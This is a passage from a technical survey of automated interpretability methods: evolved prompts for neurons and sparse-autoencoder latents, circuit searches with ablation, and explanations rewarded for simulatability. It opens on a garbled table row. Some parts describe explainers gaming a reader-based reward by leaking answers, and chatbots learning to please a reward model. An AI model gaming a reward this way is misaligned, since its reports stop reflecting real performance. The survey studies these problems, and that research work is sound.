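| OPLE COURT) st Additional Attours shinelicense Copyright Sent | 6.71 | 11.96 | 5.51 | −5.25 | −112.90 |

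Each prompt scores highest at one value of λ. The last prompt activates the neuron most, but a reader can't tell why. The fluent prompt doesn't activate the neuron at all.

Cross-entropy seems to be a reasonable measure of fluency. Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, compared it with human ratings on a small set of texts and found a correlation of 0.94. They also warn that very low values often come from text that repeats the same word.

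Replacing one token at a time can leave the search stuck. If an important word consists of two tokens, replacing either one alone makes the text worse, even if replacing both would improve it. EPO therefore discards all but one prompt every 30 rounds and rebuilds the population from it. Even so, the highest value found in each of 60 runs on one neuron ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, so a weak result from a single run is poor evidence that no stronger input exists. Graham and colleagues developed two variants of EPO in which a language model periodically rewrites several tokens at once.

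### What the evolved prompts revealed

Those 60 runs were on neuron 5 in layer 10 of Pythia-12B. The neuron's strongest prompts contained phrases that introduce examples, such as "for example", "i.e." and the Spanish "ejemplo". Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that dataset examples could have shown much of this. But EPO also found misspellings such as "Exsample", and odd combinations such as "ie for example" and "example f.ie.", which would be very hard to find in a dataset. The combinations suggest that the neuron responds to several phrases separately and that their effects add up.

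Evolved prompts about as natural as normal text, with a cross-entropy of about 4, raised the neuron's value 1 to 1.5 units above the best examples from 500 million tokens of the Pile. But when Thompson and colleagues tried 50 random directions in each of seven layers, EPO beat a search of 100 million tokens only if they allowed unnatural prompts. With cross-entropy limited to 6, the dataset search did slightly better. So EPO is most useful for studying how a component behaves on unusual text.

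"Example neuron" is also too simple a name. Many unrelated prompts activate the neuron at values of up to 5, and example phrases dominate only above that. Another neuron, in layer 3, responded strongly to words like "subsystem", to list numbers such as "1:" and to "depending". EPO found prompts that activated it more strongly than the best dataset example, but Thompson and colleagues could not work out what it does.

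A search can also succeed in a way the researcher did not intend. Graham and colleagues used EPO to rewrite a sentence in a story about a politician's healthcare plan, to make a model more likely to predict that economists found the plan "rash" rather than "sound". EPO produced a garbled sentence about shingles, fever and headache, which made "rash" more likely in its medical sense. The result shows that such words favour "rash", but not how the model judges policies.

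### ADAPT and the value of fluency

A language model seems to represent more features than an activation has numbers, so a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild activations from a large set of directions, using only a few at a time. These directions, called latents, are more likely than neurons to correspond to a single feature. Shabalin, Tan and colleagues applied EPO to latents from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, in *Evolutionary Prompt Optimization for SAE Feature Visualization* (2024). They consider GCG's nonsensical prompts less useful for understanding which features a network detects.

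In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) questioned whether fluency helps. Their method, also called ADAPT, first builds prompts by adding tokens that are likely under the language model, either at the end or in the middle, and keeping the prompts that activate the latent most. It has to insert tokens in the middle too because it measures the latent's activation at the last token. If a latent responded only to "foo", a search that could only add tokens at the end would produce "foo foo foo" and never improve the context before it.

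ADAPT then improves ten prompts of up to ten tokens over 25 rounds. In each round, it chooses at random between replacements based on the gradient and replacements to which the language model assigns a high probability. The prompts belong to three groups, and ADAPT reserves two places for each, so variations on one successful prompt can't fill the whole population.

Cardoso and colleagues tested the methods on 486 latents from six layers of Gemma 2 2B, chosen to vary in how often they activate, how many different tokens activate them and how far the activation spreads across a text. ADAPT reached a higher value than GCG on 70.4 per cent of the latents, than EPO on 78.6 per cent and than BEAST on 84.0 per cent. BEAST builds prompts from likely tokens without using gradients. It did better than GCG in the last layers and worse in the early ones, which suggests why combining the two approaches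 helps.

The comparison with EPO is less informative because it does not account for fluency, which much of EPO's optimization is meant to improve. EPO also ran for only 50 rounds, compared with 300 in the original work.

In a separate experiment on 50 latents, the gradient was only a rough guide to choosing tokens. Among the tokens that GCG samples, those with the best gradients were hardly more likely than the others to improve a prompt, but they produced a disproportionate share of the large improvements.

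To test the effect of fluency, Cardoso and colleagues added a cross-entropy penalty to GCG and ran it on 50 latents, most of them difficult. GCG reached lower values as the penalty got stronger, which counts against the idea that fluency keeps a search from getting stuck. The result does not show that ADAPT's penalty is harmful, because ADAPT applies most of it in later rounds.

Fluency might still make the prompts easier to interpret. To check this, three raters, one of them an author, judged prompts for 60 latents: the same 50 plus ten for which the search had beaten the best dataset example. For each latent, the raters saw an explanation written by the authors, some dataset examples and three prompts in random order, from GCG, GCG with a moderate fluency penalty, and ADAPT. They rated each prompt from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the examples). Their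 agreement was moderate, at 0.65 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

ADAPT's prompts received significantly higher ratings than the others. The fluency penalty did not significantly change the ratings of GCG's prompts. GCG prompts with higher values tended to get higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.645, but the ten extra latents may have inflated this figure because Cardoso and colleagues chose them for their high values.

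The raters knew what to look for, which makes a pattern much easier to see. One of ADAPT's prompts contains the words "Stark magnet", which make sense to someone who knows that the targets were a latent for Marvel films (which feature Tony Stark) and a latent for magnets. Someone who didn't know this might infer neither. The study therefore shows that people can recognise a known feature in ADAPT's prompts, but not that they can discover an unknown one.

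### Concept images found by reinforcement learning

A search can look for a set of images that share a concept, such as stripes, instead of a single input. In *Explainable Concept Generation through Vision-Language Preference Learning*, Taparia, Sagar and Senanayake (2025) trained an agent to find concepts that matter to image classifiers.

A measure called TCAV scores each concept. To test whether stripes matter for "zebra", a program collects the classifier's activations for striped images and for random images, then finds the direction that best separates the two groups. The score is the share of zebra photographs for which a small step in that direction would raise the classifier's output for "zebra". The score doesn't measure how much the output would rise, so a concept that would raise it only slightly for every photograph gets the maximum score of 1.

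The agent chooses among 20 seed words or phrases, which another model extracts from pictures of the class. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, makes ten images from the chosen seed, and the program splits them into two groups and scores each group. If neither scores above 0.7, the program adjusts the generator to favour images like those in the higher-scoring group. The agent learns which seeds lead to high-scoring images because its reward is the higher of the two scores, multiplied by a factor that rises from 0.1 to 1 during training.

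Taparia and colleagues stop the process at a threshold of 0.7 because a picture of the class itself would score very well. When they let it continue with the seed "zoo" for the class "tiger", the images gradually gained stripes and orange fur until they became pictures of tigers. Such images are uninformative because they show only that the classifier responds to tigers. Taparia and colleagues can make the concepts more or less abstract by moving the threshold, but they cannot calculate which threshold gives a particular level of abstraction.

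For GoogleNet, an image classifier, the search found three concepts for "zebra". Images from the seed "stripes" scored highest, followed by those from "running", which showed trees, and those from "mud". For "tiger", two concepts about orange and black colouring scored 0.66, and "blurry image", which corresponded to the background, scored 0.62. Taparia and colleagues then trained the classifier further on 100 generated tiger images, and the scores for both colour concepts rose to 1.0. For a classifier trained to recognise blonde hair in photographs of celebrities, the seed "male face" led to images of men with long blonde hair, which suggests that the classifier associates long hair with blonde hair.

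They also showed 50 people pictures of a class, each with one generated concept and one that an older method had taken from photographs of the class. Laypeople failed to pick the generated concept as a possible reason for the classification 92 per cent of the time, and people with computer science degrees failed to pick it 65 per cent of the time. For the older method's concepts, the figures were 7 and 10 per cent. Taparia and colleagues conclude that their method finds concepts that people would not think of. But people would also reject the generated concepts if those concepts were irrelevant to the classifier. The TCAV scores alone aren't enough to rule this out, because the search maximised them.

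A better test is to delete the parts of the photographs that match each concept and observe the effect on the classifier. Taparia and colleagues did this, but their results are hard to interpret because they treat a larger area under the resulting curve as a sign of importance in the main text and describe a smaller area as better in the appendix.

### From an input to a description

Someone still has to work out a description from the inputs that a search finds. "Ie for example" fits "phrases that introduce examples", but it also fits "abbreviations and the words near them". To decide between these descriptions, a researcher has to test new inputs that fit only one of them, such as "for instance" and "Dr Smith". The researcher also has to test ordinary sentences, because a search for the highest value doesn't show what produces moderate ones. For the neuron in layer 10, such a test would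 reveal the unrelated prompts that give values of up to 5.

*Demystifying Optimized Prompts in Language Models* (2025) reports that optimized prompts contain tokens that are rare in ordinary text, and that simple classifiers can easily distinguish a model's activations on these prompts from its activations on natural ones. A component might therefore respond to gibberish for reasons that never apply to normal text. This is a good reason to prefer fluent prompts, even though Cardoso and colleagues found that a fluency penalty doesn't make prompts easier to interpret.

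A program can also search for the description itself. *Automated Feature Labeling with Token-Space Gradient Descent* optimises a label so that a language model can use it to predict when a feature is active. It found labels for features that detect animals, mammals, Chinese text and numbers, but each label was only one token long. Other methods train a language model to describe whole activations in sentences.

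## Searching for the circuit behind a behaviour

Many components of a network work together to complete a sentence, so a good description of one neuron or attention head doesn't explain how the network does it. A circuit search looks for the components that matter for one behaviour. Each candidate is a part of the network itself, and the program has to choose which components to keep and which to ablate.

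Researchers first describe the network as a graph whose nodes are its components, usually attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). An edge connects a component to a later one that reads its output. In a transformer, every component adds its output to a running total that all later components read, so almost every pair has an edge. GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs, has about 32,000 edges if each head's three inputs count separately. A circuit is a subgraph, made up of some of these nodes and edges.

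A program that tested a million subsets a second would need about 4 × 10¹⁶ years to try all 2¹⁰⁰ subsets of a hundred components. The number of subsets of GPT-2 small's edges has more than 9,600 digits. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, counts over 79,000 edges in Gemma 2 2B and notes that an exact search for the best subgraph is intractable.

### A circuit found by hand

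In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is "Mary", and the network gave the right name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3 per cent of 100,000 such sentences. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output and found a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some of these heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from "John", and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output.

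"Interpretability in the Wild" proposed testing circuits for faithfulness, completeness and minimality, and later work has adapted these tests. A faithful circuit can perform the task without the rest of the network, a complete one contains every component the network uses for the task, and a minimal one contains nothing unnecessary.

Completeness is the hardest to test. Van Breda and Acar ablate the circuit and check that the behaviour disappears, but a circuit can pass this test with a part missing. Suppose components A and B can each send the name to component C, which alone writes the output. The circuit made of A and C performs the task, and ablating it stops the behaviour because C is gone, but the circuit omits B. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes a different test by Wang and colleagues, who ablate random parts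 of the circuit in both the circuit and the whole network, then check that the two still behave alike. If they ablate A, the network still works through B but the circuit fails, which shows that the circuit is missing a part.

Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small that copy the name only when the regular name movers are ablated. An ablated network can therefore work differently from an intact one. The circuit they proposed also failed the most demanding versions of their tests.

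### Kinds of ablation

Zero ablation is simple, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on an output that is usually nonzero. Noise ablation uses values from a randomly corrupted input, which can also push the network into states it never normally reaches.

Mean ablation replaces a component's value with its average over a set of inputs, which removes whatever varies between the inputs and keeps whatever they share. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". The average keeps the information that a name should come next but not which name. Resample ablation instead uses the component's value from a single altered input.

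An experimenter can also ablate either a node, which changes what all later components receive from it, or an edge, which changes what only one of them receives.

### Evolving a circuit with PATCHES

van Breda and Acar applied an evolutionary search, called PATCHES, to a transformer that itself does symbolic regression. This network, NeSymReS, takes a set of data points and writes a formula for them one symbol at a time. The formula is readable, but the network that writes it is not. Van Breda and Acar wanted to know which components of its encoder, the half that reads the data, lead it to write a particular operator, such as sine. For each operator, they collected 500 formulas that contain it and that the network reconstructs correctly. They used 100 for the search and 400 to test the result.

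A candidate in PATCHES is a list with one number per component, and the program ablates every component whose number is above 0.5. The circuit sizes and percentages in the paper imply about 117 components. PATCHES creates candidates with CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), which draws 40 new lists in each generation from a normal distribution around a central list. Every number in the central list starts at 0.5. CMA-ES doesn't cross individual parents, and the random variation around the centre takes the place of mutating them.

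After scoring the 40 candidates, the program moves the centre towards a weighted average of the best ones. It also learns which numbers should change together. For example, if good circuits contain either head A or head B but rarely both, it learns to raise one number when it lowers the other. It takes larger random steps while the search keeps moving in one direction and smaller ones to fine-tune. A run lasts 250 generations, or 10,000 candidates.

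PATCHES minimises circuit size plus 100 times any shortfall from the required performance. A circuit of 60 components that meets the requirement scores 60, but one of 57 components that misses it by 0.02 scores 59 and so ranks higher. The search can therefore return a circuit that falls short of the requirement, so van Breda and Acar have to check each finished circuit separately.

The researchers ran PATCHES with mean ablation and with two kinds of resample ablation. One kind averages over versions of the formula in which various other operators replace the target operator. The other uses only the most closely related operator, such as cosine for sine. They measured performance either by how often the right operator was among the network's top choices or by the score the network gave it. These combinations produced 28 circuits for eight operators.

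### Why greedy search can miss a small circuit

The usual alternative is greedy pruning, which starts with the whole network, ablates one component at a time, and leaves out each one whose removal does little harm. Suppose component A can do a job alone, and B and C can do it together. If the program tests A first, it removes A because the network still works through B and C. It must then keep both B and C, so it ends with two components instead of one. PATCHES can compare the two complete circuits and choose the smaller one.

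Van Breda and Acar ran both methods on the same tasks. The table gives the number of components in each circuit when they used mean ablation and measured performance by the network's top choices.

| Operator | PATCHES | Greedy pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 61 | 75 |
| Exponential | 58 | 75 |
| Logarithm | 50 | 87 |
| Power | 88 | 99 |
| Sine | 57 | 56 |
| Tangent | 65 | 79 |

PATCHES found a smaller circuit than greedy pruning in 22 of the 24 settings where both were tried, tied in one and found a larger circuit in the other. Its circuits averaged 66 components, against 83 for greedy pruning. The sine result also shows that a minimal circuit isn't necessarily the smallest. The minimality test removes one component at a time, so a circuit of 57 components can pass it even though a quite different circuit of 56 exists.

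The comparison gives PATCHES a larger search budget. Its 10,000 candidates would be enough to test each of the 117 components about 85 times, while greedy pruning stops when a sweep through the layers finds nothing more to remove. Repeating greedy pruning in many different orders might have closed some of the gap.

Ranking the components by their individual effects worked much worse. For the sine operator, van Breda and Acar ablated all the components and restored them one by one, starting with those that had the largest individual effects. Restoring the first 50 didn't change the score. They also trained small classifiers to detect from a component's activations whether a formula contained the operator. For sine, the classifiers were right about 94 per cent of the time for components inside the circuit and 93 per cent for those outside it, so a component can evidently hold information that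 the network doesn't use.

### The circuits that passed

Of the 28 circuits, 13 passed all three tests on formulas that the search had not used. To pass, a circuit had to come within 10 percentage points of the full network's performance, and ablating it had to reduce the network's performance to below 25 per cent. Mean ablation produced 11 of the 13 passes in 12 attempts, and the two kinds of resample ablation produced the other 2 in 16 attempts.

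Resample ablation often failed because it left too much information in the network. With every component ablated, the network still had addition among its top three predictions 99 per cent of the time, so no circuit for addition could pass the completeness test. With mean ablation, the search returned circuits with no components for addition and multiplication, which van Breda and Acar attribute to the network producing these common operators by default. They recommend mean ablation because it produces correct circuits more often, but more circuits would also pass if the test were easier.

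The results for logarithms give some reason to think that it is. Where the logarithm is the right operator in the test formulas, the full network makes it the first choice 31 per cent of the time, but one of the "correct" circuits does so 66 per cent of the time. Van Breda and Acar define faithfulness by the absolute difference from the network, so this circuit should have failed, but they seem to have penalised only shortfalls. Another circuit never made the logarithm its first choice, but passed because the score it gave the logarithm was close enough to the network's.

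Every formula in these tests also contains the operator in question, so a circuit that favoured the logarithm whatever the data would do well. Van Breda and Acar found that some circuits produced the right operator in up to 23 per cent of cases where the full network had failed, and they take this as evidence that the circuits are specialised. A bias towards one operator could give the same result. Testing the circuits on formulas without the operator would help to decide between these explanations.

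The circuits are also large for explanations, containing between 40 and 78 per cent of the components that the search could remove. Van Breda and Acar suggest that a network with only about 20 output symbols has to spread its computation across many components. If so, a better search wouldn't find much smaller circuits.

### Learning to prune with MechRL

PATCHES starts from scratch for each operator, so it doesn't use what it learned about sine when it searches for cosine. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train one agent to prune GPT-2 small for many behaviours, then tested the agent on new behaviours.

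Because 32,000 edges would be too many for the agent to choose from, Khadka first ran EAP-IG for each behaviour, which uses gradients to estimate how much each edge matters, and kept the top 3,000. For each of these edges, the agent observes the estimated importance, the layers and types of the two components it connects, and whether it is still present. The agent also observes each component's layer, type and connections, and six summary numbers, such as the current faithfulness and the share of edges left. It receives no information about the wording of the prompts, which helps explain how it can work on a behaviour it has not encountered before.

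At each step, the agent can remove 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, remove all remaining edges out of one component, or stop. It can't restore an edge, and an episode lasts at most 150 steps. After each removal, the program runs GPT-2 small on the prompts, using activations from altered prompts for every edge outside the circuit, and compares the predictions with those of the intact network. Faithfulness, f, is 1 if the predictions are identical and 0 if they differ as much as they do when every edge is removed. Under the definitions used for rule sets, this measure is closer to fidelity, although the program calculates it by intervening in the network.

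With k edges left, the agent's position is worth:

- Φ = (1 − k/3,000) − 5 × max(0, τ − f)

The target τ is the faithfulness of all 3,000 edges together. The reward for each step is the change in Φ, so the agent learns immediately whether a cut was worthwhile. Removing 150 edges adds 0.05 to Φ, and falling 0.01 below the target subtracts 0.05. The agent therefore gains if it removes more than 150 edges for each 0.01 of shortfall. The factor of 5 sets this trade-off, much as the length penalty does for rule sets.

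Khadka trained the agent on twelve behaviours, four variants of each of three tasks. The first task is the one with Mary and John. The second is to complete "The war lasted from 1812 to 18" with a number above 12. The third is to name the next argument in a Python function's documentation. Training used a policy gradient method and took about 600,000 runs of GPT-2 small.

### New behaviours and the warm start

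Khadka then froze the agent and applied it to seven other behaviours, such as completing "The capital of France is" or choosing "is" after "The author near the cars". He also tried a warm start, training the agent on the new behaviour for another 80 rounds, compared with 1,200 in the original training. The table includes ACDC, a greedy method that removes every edge whose ablation changes the output by less than a set amount. For ACDC, Khadka reports the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.9, or the most faithful one if none reached 0.9.

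| Behaviour | Edges, frozen agent | Edges, warm start | Faithfulness, warm start | Edges, ACDC | Faithfulness, ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gendered pronoun | 628 | 390 | 0.995 | 67 | 0.94 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 480 | 440 | 0.937 | 163 | 0.91 |
| Acronyms | 491 | 445 | 0.957 | 103 | 0.94 |
| Simple syllogism | 1,175 | 290 | 0.920 | 108 | 0.93 |
| Opposite syllogism | 779 | 700 | 0.943 | 155 | 0.92 |
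| Country and capital | 753 | 650 | 0.892 | 113 | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice | 819 | 700 | 0.933 | 217 | 0.94 |

The frozen agent found useful circuits without any training on these behaviours, though their faithfulness ranged from 0.826 for the simple syllogism to 0.997 for the gendered pronoun. The warm start made every circuit smaller, by only 8 to 15 per cent for five of the seven behaviours but by 75 per cent for the simple syllogism, whose faithfulness also rose to 0.920.

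To check whether the earlier training was responsible, Khadka also trained new agents from scratch on each behaviour for 200 rounds. These agents found circuits 1.3 to 3.3 times as large as those from the warm start, which is good evidence that the earlier training taught the agent something general about pruning.

The agent also did more than copy the ranking from EAP-IG. It was tested on ten behaviours, the seven new ones and one from each training task. On nine of them, its circuit was at least as faithful as a circuit made of the same number of top-ranked edges. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the agent's edges ranked too low to be in that second circuit, and deleting them reduced faithfulness on nine of the ten behaviours.

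Earlier researchers had identified important components for six of the new behaviours, and the agent's circuits contained nearly all of them, including 11 of the 12 for subject-verb agreement. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because GPT-2 small's graph has only 158 nodes, and a circuit with several hundred edges may include most of them whether or not they matter. The result would be more informative with a count of the other components in each circuit.

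### A fresh search or a learned one

Greedy pruning did better against MechRL than against PATCHES. ACDC found smaller circuits on nine of the ten behaviours, where the agent's were 1.4 to 5.8 times as large. On the tenth, country and capital, neither method reached a faithfulness of 0.9. The agent's circuits are larger partly because it aims for the faithfulness of all 3,000 edges rather than 0.9, so it keeps some edges that ACDC can drop. But for the simple syllogism, ACDC's circuit was both smaller and slightly more faithful.

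Reusing the frozen agent saves computation overall only after many behaviours. It makes sixteen attempts at each behaviour and keeps the most faithful circuit, which takes about 2,500 runs of GPT-2 small, while ACDC needs about 8,300 on average. At that rate, the agent would have to handle more than 100 behaviours to save as many runs as its training used. The warm start adds about 40,000 runs per behaviour, so an agent that uses it always needs more runs than ACDC. Khadka claims no saving in total computation, and presents the work as evidence that a program can learn to find circuits and apply what it has learned to new behaviours.

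For now, a fresh search is therefore the better choice for explaining one behaviour. The results don't show whether evolution or reinforcement learning is better in general, because PATCHES chose among about 117 components of one network and MechRL chose among 3,000 edges of another.

The initial filter also limits what MechRL can find. Khadka left out induction, in which a network continues a pattern that occurred earlier in the text, because a faithful circuit for it needed a candidate set of about 16,000 edges. The agent's results therefore cover only behaviours that a relatively small part of the network can reproduce.

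### How the ablation changes the verdict

The circuit for Mary and John is the most studied circuit in a language model, so it is a good test of faithfulness scores. Wang and colleagues measured how much higher the network scored the right name than the wrong one, and the circuit alone produced 87 per cent of the full network's difference. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured the same circuit in other reasonable ways and got results from below 0 to above 100 per cent. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score, while resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation. Even the version that best matched the original description of the circuit, which ablated edges, gave a median well over 100 per cent.

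The score also depends on whether we average before or after calculating percentages. Suppose that on two prompts the full network's differences are 4 and 1 and the circuit's are 3 and 2. The averages are equal, so the circuit scores 100 per cent. If we calculate a percentage for each prompt first, we get 75 and 200, which average 137.5. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which gave lower scores for the real circuit. Miller and colleagues also found that results varied widely between prompts, so the circuit matches the network on average but not on many of the prompts.

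Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation partly defines the task. They show this with a tiny transformer whose weights come from a known program, which calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". One edge carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Resample ablation replaces the position with an identical value, so the edge seems unnecessary. Zero ablation removes the position, and the network fails without it. The two ablations therefore give different circuits, each correct for its own ablation. Three search methods that used resample ablation all recovered the circuit for resample ablation perfectly, but they had failed when judged against the circuit for zero ablation.

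Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, warn that the choice of ablation can reverse the ranking of search methods. Their results with the CircuitKIT software are an example. They ran six methods on the Mary and John task and scored each circuit twice, once by patching in activations from altered prompts and once by zero ablation. The last column shows the share of 15 well-known heads from Wang and colleagues' circuit that each method found.

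| Method | Score with patching | Score with zero ablation | Known heads found |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.000 | 0.883 | 0.600 |
| EAP-IG | 1.000 | 0.698 | 0.600 |
| EAP-GP | 1.000 | 0.217 | 0.667 |
| CD-T | 0.894 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| IBCircuit | 0.490 | 0.709 | 0.333 |
| ACDC | 0.208 | 0.039 | 0.133 |

Switching from patching to zero ablation drops EAP-GP from a tie for first place to fifth and raises CD-T from fourth to first. The three EAP methods rank edges by the estimated effect of patching, so their perfect scores on the patching test are not surprising. ACDC's low scores are weak evidence about greedy search, because Seth and colleagues had to convert its edges into a fixed number of nodes.

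CD-T's circuit scores well on both tests without containing any of the known heads. Twelve of its top fifteen components are MLPs. In their circuit experiments, Wang and colleagues kept all the MLPs in place and looked for attention heads, even though the network can't do the task without the MLPs after the first layer. The two circuits may therefore describe different parts of the same mechanism, or the network may have more than one subgraph that can do the task. The faithfulness scores can't distinguish between these possibilities.

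A circuit's score depends on the prompts as well as the ablation. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports scores for circuits found automatically on one kind of sentence and tested on others. In GPT-2, one circuit found on sentences that name the recipient before the giver scored −0.12 on those sentences and 0.20 on sentences with the names in the opposite order.

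A behaviour with one name may have more than one circuit. Sun measured the importance of each edge in Gemma 2 2B as it added numbers of different lengths. The results fell into about five groups, and the network used its edges differently depending on whether the first or the second number was longer. Swapping the two lengths could also change its accuracy by more than 20 points. A search for "the addition circuit" over all these sums would hide these differences.

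### What the parts compute

A circuit shows which parts of a network produce a behaviour, but not what each part does. Knowing the 57 components behind sine, for example, doesn't explain how the network recognises a wave in a set of points. Khadka states that MechRL automates only the search, and that people still have to interpret the components.

For the Mary and John circuit, that interpretation took separate experiments. Wang and colleagues suspected that the name movers copy whichever name they attend to. They calculated what these heads would write if they attended fully to a given name, and found that name among the top five predictions more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. They needed other tests for the heads that detect repeated names and for those that redirect attention. Fitted formulas or programs could describe some components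 automatically, but someone would still have to test whether the descriptions together reproduce the behaviour.

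## Written explanations rewarded for predicting behaviour

Language models can write explanations with little compute, and readers can follow them without knowing what an attention head is. But a program can't run a sentence as it runs a formula, so scoring a written explanation requires a reader.

### Predictions with and without the explanation

Simulatability is how well a reader can predict a target model's outputs using an explanation. In the basic test, which *Calibrating Trust of Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems with Decompositional Probes* (2022) attributes to Doshi-Velez and Kim, a person receives an explanation and an input and predicts the model's output. Simulatability is therefore a kind of fidelity that depends on the reader as well as the explanation.

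A high score doesn't mean much unless we know how the reader would have done without the explanation. Suppose someone guesses a bank network's decisions on ten applicants from common sense and gets 7 right. With an explanation, the same person gets 9 right, so the explanation has added only 0.2. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) builds this comparison into two phases. The reader P first sees a question x, the target model's answer y and a changed question x′, and predicts the answer to x′. The reader then predicts again with the explanation e:

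- without the explanation: P(x, y, x′)
- with the explanation: P(x, y, e, x′)

Only the explanation e differs, so the change in the reader's success measures what e contributed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) also measures how much better a reader predicts with the explanation than without it. Across seven domains, it found that leading language models' explanations of their own answers help to predict the models' behaviour.

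An explanation can also be right but narrow. "Debts above 20,000 lead to refusal" may perfectly predict the network's decisions for applicants with large debts but be no help in predicting its decisions for others. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) therefore proposes separate scores for generality (how far an explanation applies beyond the case it was written for) and precision (whether the resulting predictions are correct).

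### A language model as the reader

Training an explainer takes far more readings than people can do, so a second language model usually reads the explanations and predicts the target model's outputs. The explainer's reward can be the share of outputs that this reader predicts correctly. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) gives the reader typical instructions. The reader receives a question, the target model's answer and explanation, and a changed question, and must give the letter that the target model will choose for the changed question.

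An explainer can earn this reward by simply giving away the answer. If the reader has to predict the same answer that the explanation is about, "I chose B because B fits best" is enough. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proposed a correction for this in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. An explanation leaks if the reader can tell the model's answer from the explanation alone. They measured how much explanations improve the reader's predictions, separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, and averaged the two results with equal weight.

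Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak and improve the reader's accuracy by 0.3, while the other 10 don't leak and don't help. The ordinary average gain is 0.27, and the adjusted gain is 0.15. The correction helps, but the adjusted gain still comes entirely from the leaking explanations, and the estimate for the others depends on only ten cases. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) warns that frequent leakage can make the correction ineffective. Hase and colleagues also trained models to write explanations that help a simulated reader, with a penalty for leakage. This training could improve the adjusted score.

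The reader may also ignore the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models act as readers and predict the outputs of text classifiers. They chose texts so that the classifier was right on half of them, so a reader who always gave the correct label would score 0.5. Readers given only a description of the task and the names of the classes, with no information about the classifier, scored above 0.7 on several data sets. To do so, they had to match at least 40 per cent of the classifier's mistakes. Perhaps texts that mislead one model tend to mislead another.

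Explanations improved these scores only slightly for three of the four readers, and the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, showed the reverse pattern. Very different explanations could score the same. For a classifier that had to distinguish dentists from physicians and surgeons, one method listed words such as "teeth" and "D.D.S." as signs of a dentist, while another listed academic words such as "Professor" as signs that someone was not a dentist. Both averaged 0.712 on these classes. Poché and colleagues suspect that the readers mostly solve the classification task themselves, though they accept that the results don't prove it. Explicitly telling the reader to simulate the classifier generally made the reader's predictions worse.

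Another remedy is to hide the names of the classes behind labels such as "Class_1", so that the reader needs the explanation to know which is which. Poché and colleagues showed that this creates a new kind of leakage. They wrote an "explanation" that only names the class behind each label, and it outscored every real method of the same type despite containing no information about how the classifier works. They recommend including this baseline in any test with hidden labels, and using more cases that the target model gets wrong, where predicting the model differs from solving the task.

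### OPeX

Malladi and Srivastava used simulatability as a reward to train OPeX, an explainer with 8 billion parameters. Simulatability measures how well an explanation predicts the target model's outputs on new inputs. A second reward, recoverability, measures whether the explanation recovers the model's outputs on examples already seen.

In an invented example, the explainer is given the bank network's decisions on eight applicants and writes "It refuses people with savings below 3,000 unless they earn more than 50,000". If a reader who follows this sentence matches all eight decisions, recoverability is 1. If the reader also matches 17 of 20 decisions on new applicants, simulatability is 0.85. Recoverability alone would give a score of 1 to a list of the eight decisions. Rewarding simulatability as well removes the incentive for this crudest kind of leakage, because the list is useless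 for new applicants. A reader could still ignore the sentence and judge the applicants by common sense.

After training with GRPO, OPeX reached a recoverability of about 0.99 and a simulatability of about 0.85 across structured-data and text tasks. Malladi and Srivastava report that it outperformed GPT-4o, Llama-3.3-70B, models that reason step by step, MaNtLE (an earlier explainer) and explanations written by people. The human explanations may have done worse because people tend to explain the right answer, and the target model may have reached its answer differently or got it wrong.

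The gap between 0.99 and 0.85 resembles the gap between a rule set's fit on training cases and on test cases. On average, the explanations lead to a wrong prediction for about one new input in seven. The 0.85 also includes any correct predictions a reader could have made without the explanations. A study with human readers is better evidence that the explanations are informative, because the readers' classification accuracy was 15 per cent better with OPeX than with strong alternatives.

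Human readers matter here because an explanation that scores well with one language model as its reader may score badly with another. *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (2026) hid the chosen move in explanations of chess moves and asked other models to infer it. Given the same explanations, GPT-4.1-mini named the right move for 38 to 40 per cent of them, Llama-3.3-70B for about 7 per cent and Qwen3-32B for 6 to 10 per cent. An explainer trained with a single reader could therefore learn to write hints that help only that reader.

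Rewarding explanations for some other quality seems to improve simulatability less than rewarding simulatability directly. *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness* (2025) trained models to write more consistent explanations. Consistency improved by 43 to 292 per cent, but scores on a test of how well the explanations help an observer predict the model improved by only 1.5 to 9.7 per cent.

### Testing reasons by editing the text

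A reader can predict a network's outputs from a reason that the network doesn't use, as with income and savings in the bank example. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests reasons by intervention instead. It studies reward models, networks that read a chatbot's response and output only a number, its score. Developers use these scores as the reward when they train the chatbot. If a reward model gives extra points for a friendly tone, the chatbot will learn to be friendly whether or not its answers improve.

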